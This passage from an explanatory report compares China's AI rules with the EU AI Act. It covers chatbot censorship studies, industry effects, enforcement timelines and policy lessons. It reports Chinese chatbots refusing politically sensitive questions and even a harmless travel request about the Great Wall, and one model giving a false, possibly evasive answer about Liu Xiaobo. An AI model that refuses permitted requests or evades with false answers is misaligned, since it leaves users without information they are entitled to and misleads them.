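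When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. In the supporting data, Baichuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, followed by questions about ethnic minorities. Questions about Chinese leaders and policies drew few refusals.

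The error rates are less clear-cut. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, around 22 percent, but Baichuan and ChatGLM were at about 8 percent, within the GPT models' range of 6 to 10 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That could be deliberate evasion or an ordinary hallucination, and the two can't be told apart from the error rate.

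It is also hard to say how much of the pattern comes from regulation. Decades of censorship have removed subjects from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on Chinese text might know little about Tiananmen even if China had no AI rules. Pan and Xu made three comparisons that bear on this:

- They asked the questions in English as well, except of Ernie Bot. If Chinese training text were the whole explanation, the refusals should mostly disappear in English. Refusals did fall, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models.
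- They looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, for example on Deng Xiaoping or the charity law. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, so general technical weakness cannot explain the gap. Censored training data still could, because these are subjects that the Chinese internet covers.
- They compared models by date. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. But it is a single model with academic origins, which may explain the difference.

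Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that regulation causes the censorship. It also could not separate the effects of the 2023 measures from those of older censorship rules that already applied to the same companies.

Ablove and colleagues studied five Chinese chatbot services in March 2025 and found blocking systems outside the models, which cannot be a product of training data. Training data also matters. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a study in *Nature* in which researchers further trained an American model, Llama 2, on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news. Its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. The experiment measured the slant of answers rather than refusals, so the two findings are compatible.

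Regulation and training data are not fully separate causes, because regulation can influence which data a company uses, as it did when Baichuan changed its data sources during the CAC's campaign.

### Strong models and hidden costs

China's rules have not crippled its AI industry, which has many strong developers and models close to the best American ones. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, though perhaps on a different measure. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers.

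The rules may still have made Chinese models worse. Nobody knows how good the models would be without them, and other factors also affect the gap with American models. Chip controls hold Chinese developers back, while efficient methods help them. American agencies also accuse six Chinese companies of training on the output of American models, but analysts in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

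Performance rankings also leave out much of what users lose to censorship. A model can lead the world in coding, as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did in June, and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen. Models sometimes refuse even harmless requests. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions near the site praise Mao Zedong.

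The rules burden developers mainly when they launch a product. The exemption for research lets a laboratory build and test a model before the Interim Measures apply, which may be one reason the models are so good. A public chatbot, however, needs filters, a security assessment and staff to track which topics have become sensitive. Large companies can afford this more easily than start-ups can, and the CAC's filing totals do not include developers who decided not to file. Brussee also expected restrictions on data sources to damage the quality of the models. The models' progress since 2023 suggests that the damage was smaller than Brussee feared, or that it is mostly in subjects the rankings do not cover.

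## How do the rules compare with the EU AI Act, and what can Europe learn?

The EU AI Act is a single law for nearly all uses of AI, and its duties grow with the harm a use could do to people's health, safety or rights. China's duties depend more on whether a service can influence the public. The heaviest Chinese duties fall on popular chatbots and feeds, while many of the heaviest European duties will fall on tools such as software that screens job applicants. EU law already contains versions of most of the ideas that commentators have suggested borrowing from China, and the EU had proposed some of them before China published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms.

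### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Commission describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and the scraping of photos from the internet to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as tools that sort CVs, score exams or check visa applications, are legal but will need risk assessments, good data, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots and generated media, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no new duties for the vast majority of systems, such as spam filters.

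The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build other products. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes further duties for models with "systemic risk", such as those that could help someone carry out a biological attack. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), though the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or designate one below it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

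These duties start in stages. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Chatbot disclosure and labelling | 2 August 2026 |
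| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material; hidden marks for generators launched before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and migration | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards, and member states were slow to set up authorities. The amendment postponing the duties on hiring and similar uses took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. As of December 2026, the part of the Act that differs most from China's rules therefore does not yet apply.

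The Commission can enforce much of the rest. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order corrections. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Enforcement of the bans and the new transparency rules began the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office shares that work with national authorities.

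### One chatbot in both systems

Suppose a company trains its own large model and launches a general chatbot in both China and the EU in December 2026. The chatbot can also generate speech and images.

Before launching the chatbot in China, the company needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing, because the service is public and can influence opinion. It must also use lawful training data and verify its users' identities. In the EU, no authority has to approve the chatbot. The company prepares documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. If the model crosses the computing threshold, the company also notifies the Commission and tests for systemic risks. The company judges its own compliance, and the AI Office may check it.

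The result would be different for a tool that ranks job applicants. Once the EU's high-risk duties start, its provider will have to put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and enter it in a public database. In China, such a tool might not meet the public-opinion test.

The labelling duties are more alike. The EU requires chatbots to be identified to users as machines and their output to carry machine-readable marks. Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them visibly, though the Act allows a less intrusive notice for obvious satire or fiction. China also requires visible and hidden labels, but it makes platforms check files for them.

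The CAC and its local offices check the Chinese service. In the EU, only the AI Office supervises this chatbot, because the company that provides it also made the model. A start-up that built a chatbot on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority. AI Office staff can enter business premises, copy records and demand access to the system. The Office must show the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the file and publish the main content of its decisions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

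Suppose the chatbot falsely tells users that a local politician took bribes. The Chinese provider is responsible as the producer of the statement, and must stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter. A user who spreads the claim may also face legal consequences. Online defamation counts as "serious", and therefore potentially criminal, once it has over 5,000 views or 500 shares, according to Ge Chen, a law professor at Durham University. Chen wrote the China chapter of a study on AI and free speech led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) at The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank.

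The AI Act does not settle who must compensate the politician. That depends mostly on national defamation law, so the answer may vary between countries. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will help people injured by defective products, but it does not cover damage to reputation.

The Chinese rules on generative AI set no fines, so regulators would apply other laws, issue a warning or, in serious cases, suspend the service. A single false answer would probably bring no fine under the EU AI Act, which does not require every answer to be true. Failing to disclose or label AI content can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna, lawyers at WH Partners. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing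 New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

### Judging results or precautions

In the China Observers article, Brussee argues that China differs fundamentally from the EU in judging platforms by results and holding everyone from app stores to group moderators responsible for content. If a Chinese platform's algorithm recommends a post that criticises Xi, the platform is liable as well as the author. The EU pays more attention to the precautions a company took.

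Brussee considers this very effective, partly because most Chinese technology companies earn their money at home and have little leverage over the state. But it encourages over-censorship, because companies that cannot cite their precautions as a defence have good reason to delete anything doubtful.

Even the EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes, which is unusually strict by European standards, applies to a general image generator only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider with good safeguards therefore does not break the ban just because one image gets through. China's softened duty on accuracy partly follows this approach, but the provider is still responsible for forbidden content.

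### Vertical and horizontal rules

O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, call the EU's approach mainly horizontal, because one law covers many uses of AI. China's approach is mainly vertical, with separate rules for different uses. Vertical rules can be precise. For example, a duty to get someone's consent before imitating their voice makes sense for deepfakes but not for a delivery app.

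Vertical rules can also be quick to introduce. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took about six months from first draft to entry into force, and those on generative AI took four. The EU's high-risk duties will start more than six years after the Commission proposed them in April 2021. China is faster partly because the CAC does not need a parliament's consent. The drawback of vertical rules is that they accumulate, and O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan warn of a patchwork that is expensive to comply with.

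A horizontal law is more predictable and leaves fewer gaps, but somebody has to make its general requirements specific. In the EU, standards bodies do much of this work. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan worried that industry would dominate those bodies and set weak standards, but the first serious problem was that the standards were late and the high-risk duties had to wait for them.

They concluded that each approach needs elements of the other, and both sides have since moved in that direction. The EU's 2026 amendment exempts machinery from most of the Act's high-risk rules and leaves it to machinery law, and the deepfake ban covers one narrow kind of product. China is planning a general AI law.

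### What Europe could borrow

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, raises an objection to copying Chinese clauses. China's draft rules on generative AI contained much that democracies say they want, including bans on discrimination and protections for privacy, yet their clear purpose was to strengthen an authoritarian state. Such principles are so general that their effect depends on who enforces them and who can challenge the enforcement. Chen describes Chinese courts as subordinate to the party and says no Chinese judgment has ever weighed the constitutional right to free speech against another interest. A company or user therefore has little hope of getting a court to narrow a vague ban.

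O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan suggest combining targeted rules with tools that several sets of rules can use, such as China's algorithm registry. The objection does little to weaken this proposal, which concerns the design of regulation more than its content. But registries can serve very different purposes. China selects services for its registry by their influence on opinion and keeps most of the information from the public. The EU's database will cover systems classed as high-risk because of their possible effects on safety and rights. Most of it will be public, but only the authorities will see the entries on policing and migration. It will leave out most chatbots and recommendation algorithms, so Europe has adopted the idea only in part.

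**Training data.** In May 2023, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the EU, in *What can the EU learn from China's generative AI regulation*, to adopt two requirements from the same Chinese draft by banning the use of copyrighted content and of personal data for training without consent. This reading overstated how strict the draft was on personal data. The draft also accepted legal grounds other than consent, as does the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

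The copyright proposal is a better test of the objection. According to Chen, one Chinese agency under the party's Propaganda Department handles both copyright and press control, and officials sometimes use anti-piracy campaigns to remove critical works. In Europe, an author could enforce a similar clause in an independent court, so China's misuse of copyright is not a strong argument against adopting one. The EU has nevertheless chosen a weaker rule, under which model providers must respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining but do not need every rights holder's permission first. In July 2026 the Commission published a feasibility study on an EU-wide register of opt-outs, which could make opting out easier.

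Shrishak also wanted outsiders to assess generative AI before its release, and criticised the EU for trusting developers to assess their own systems. The Commission now plans to expand independent testing of models before they reach the market, with the new capacity due by 2027.

Brussee argues that Europe, like Xi, should decide which values algorithms serve besides profit, but that it should choose liberty, accountability and equality. The objection is strongest here, because a government that picks the values behind a news feed can easily favour its own views.

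The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, largely avoids this problem by giving the choice to users. Article 27 requires platforms, except small ones, to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. China has a similar rule that users must be able to turn off personalisation. The Commission proposed the European requirement in December 2020, eight months before the CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Unlike the European law, the Chinese rules require platforms to promote approved content even in the feed without personalisation.

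The EU requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those to elections and public debate. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, rank China last of six jurisdictions for protecting speech in AI policy, but they also criticise the EU. They think the systemic-risk duties in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act are vague enough to make companies restrict lawful political speech. They are free-speech advocates who rank the United States first, but their concern is reasonable, since Brussee describes the same reaction to vague rules in China. European companies can at least challenge a decision in court.

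**Labels and cooperation.** The most recent proposal comes from Tom Abram, a researcher at the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris. In the ISDP interview *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), Abram recommends studying China's registries and its early rules on deepfakes and labels. Abram also wants the EU and China to cooperate on technical safety and on cross-border threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

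EU law now comes closest to China's on labelling. Chinese rules in force from January 2020 required conspicuous labels on audio and video made with deep learning, before the Commission proposed labels for deepfakes in April 2021. The remaining lesson for Europe is probably China's requirement that platforms check for hidden labels. Europe could adopt this check without China's identity requirements, which make it easier to trace the author of an anonymous satire.

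Abram also raises the objection about institutions, contrasting "rule of law" with "rule by law". The EU mainly wants to protect citizens from abuse, above all by the state, while China gives the state legal power to protect the social and political order. This difference is a serious obstacle to cooperation on disinformation. Chen recalls that in early 2020, officials in Wuhan detained bloggers who had warned of a SARS-like virus. Cooperation on cyberattacks or on a common format for hidden labels looks more realistic because it does not require the two sides to agree on what is true.

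**Government use of AI.** O'Shaughnessy draws another lesson from the Chinese draft's omission of government use. The draft covered only companies, although policing, surveillance and public services are among the most consequential uses of AI. The EU Act covers many of these uses, with an exemption for national security. But most of the duties will start only in December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.
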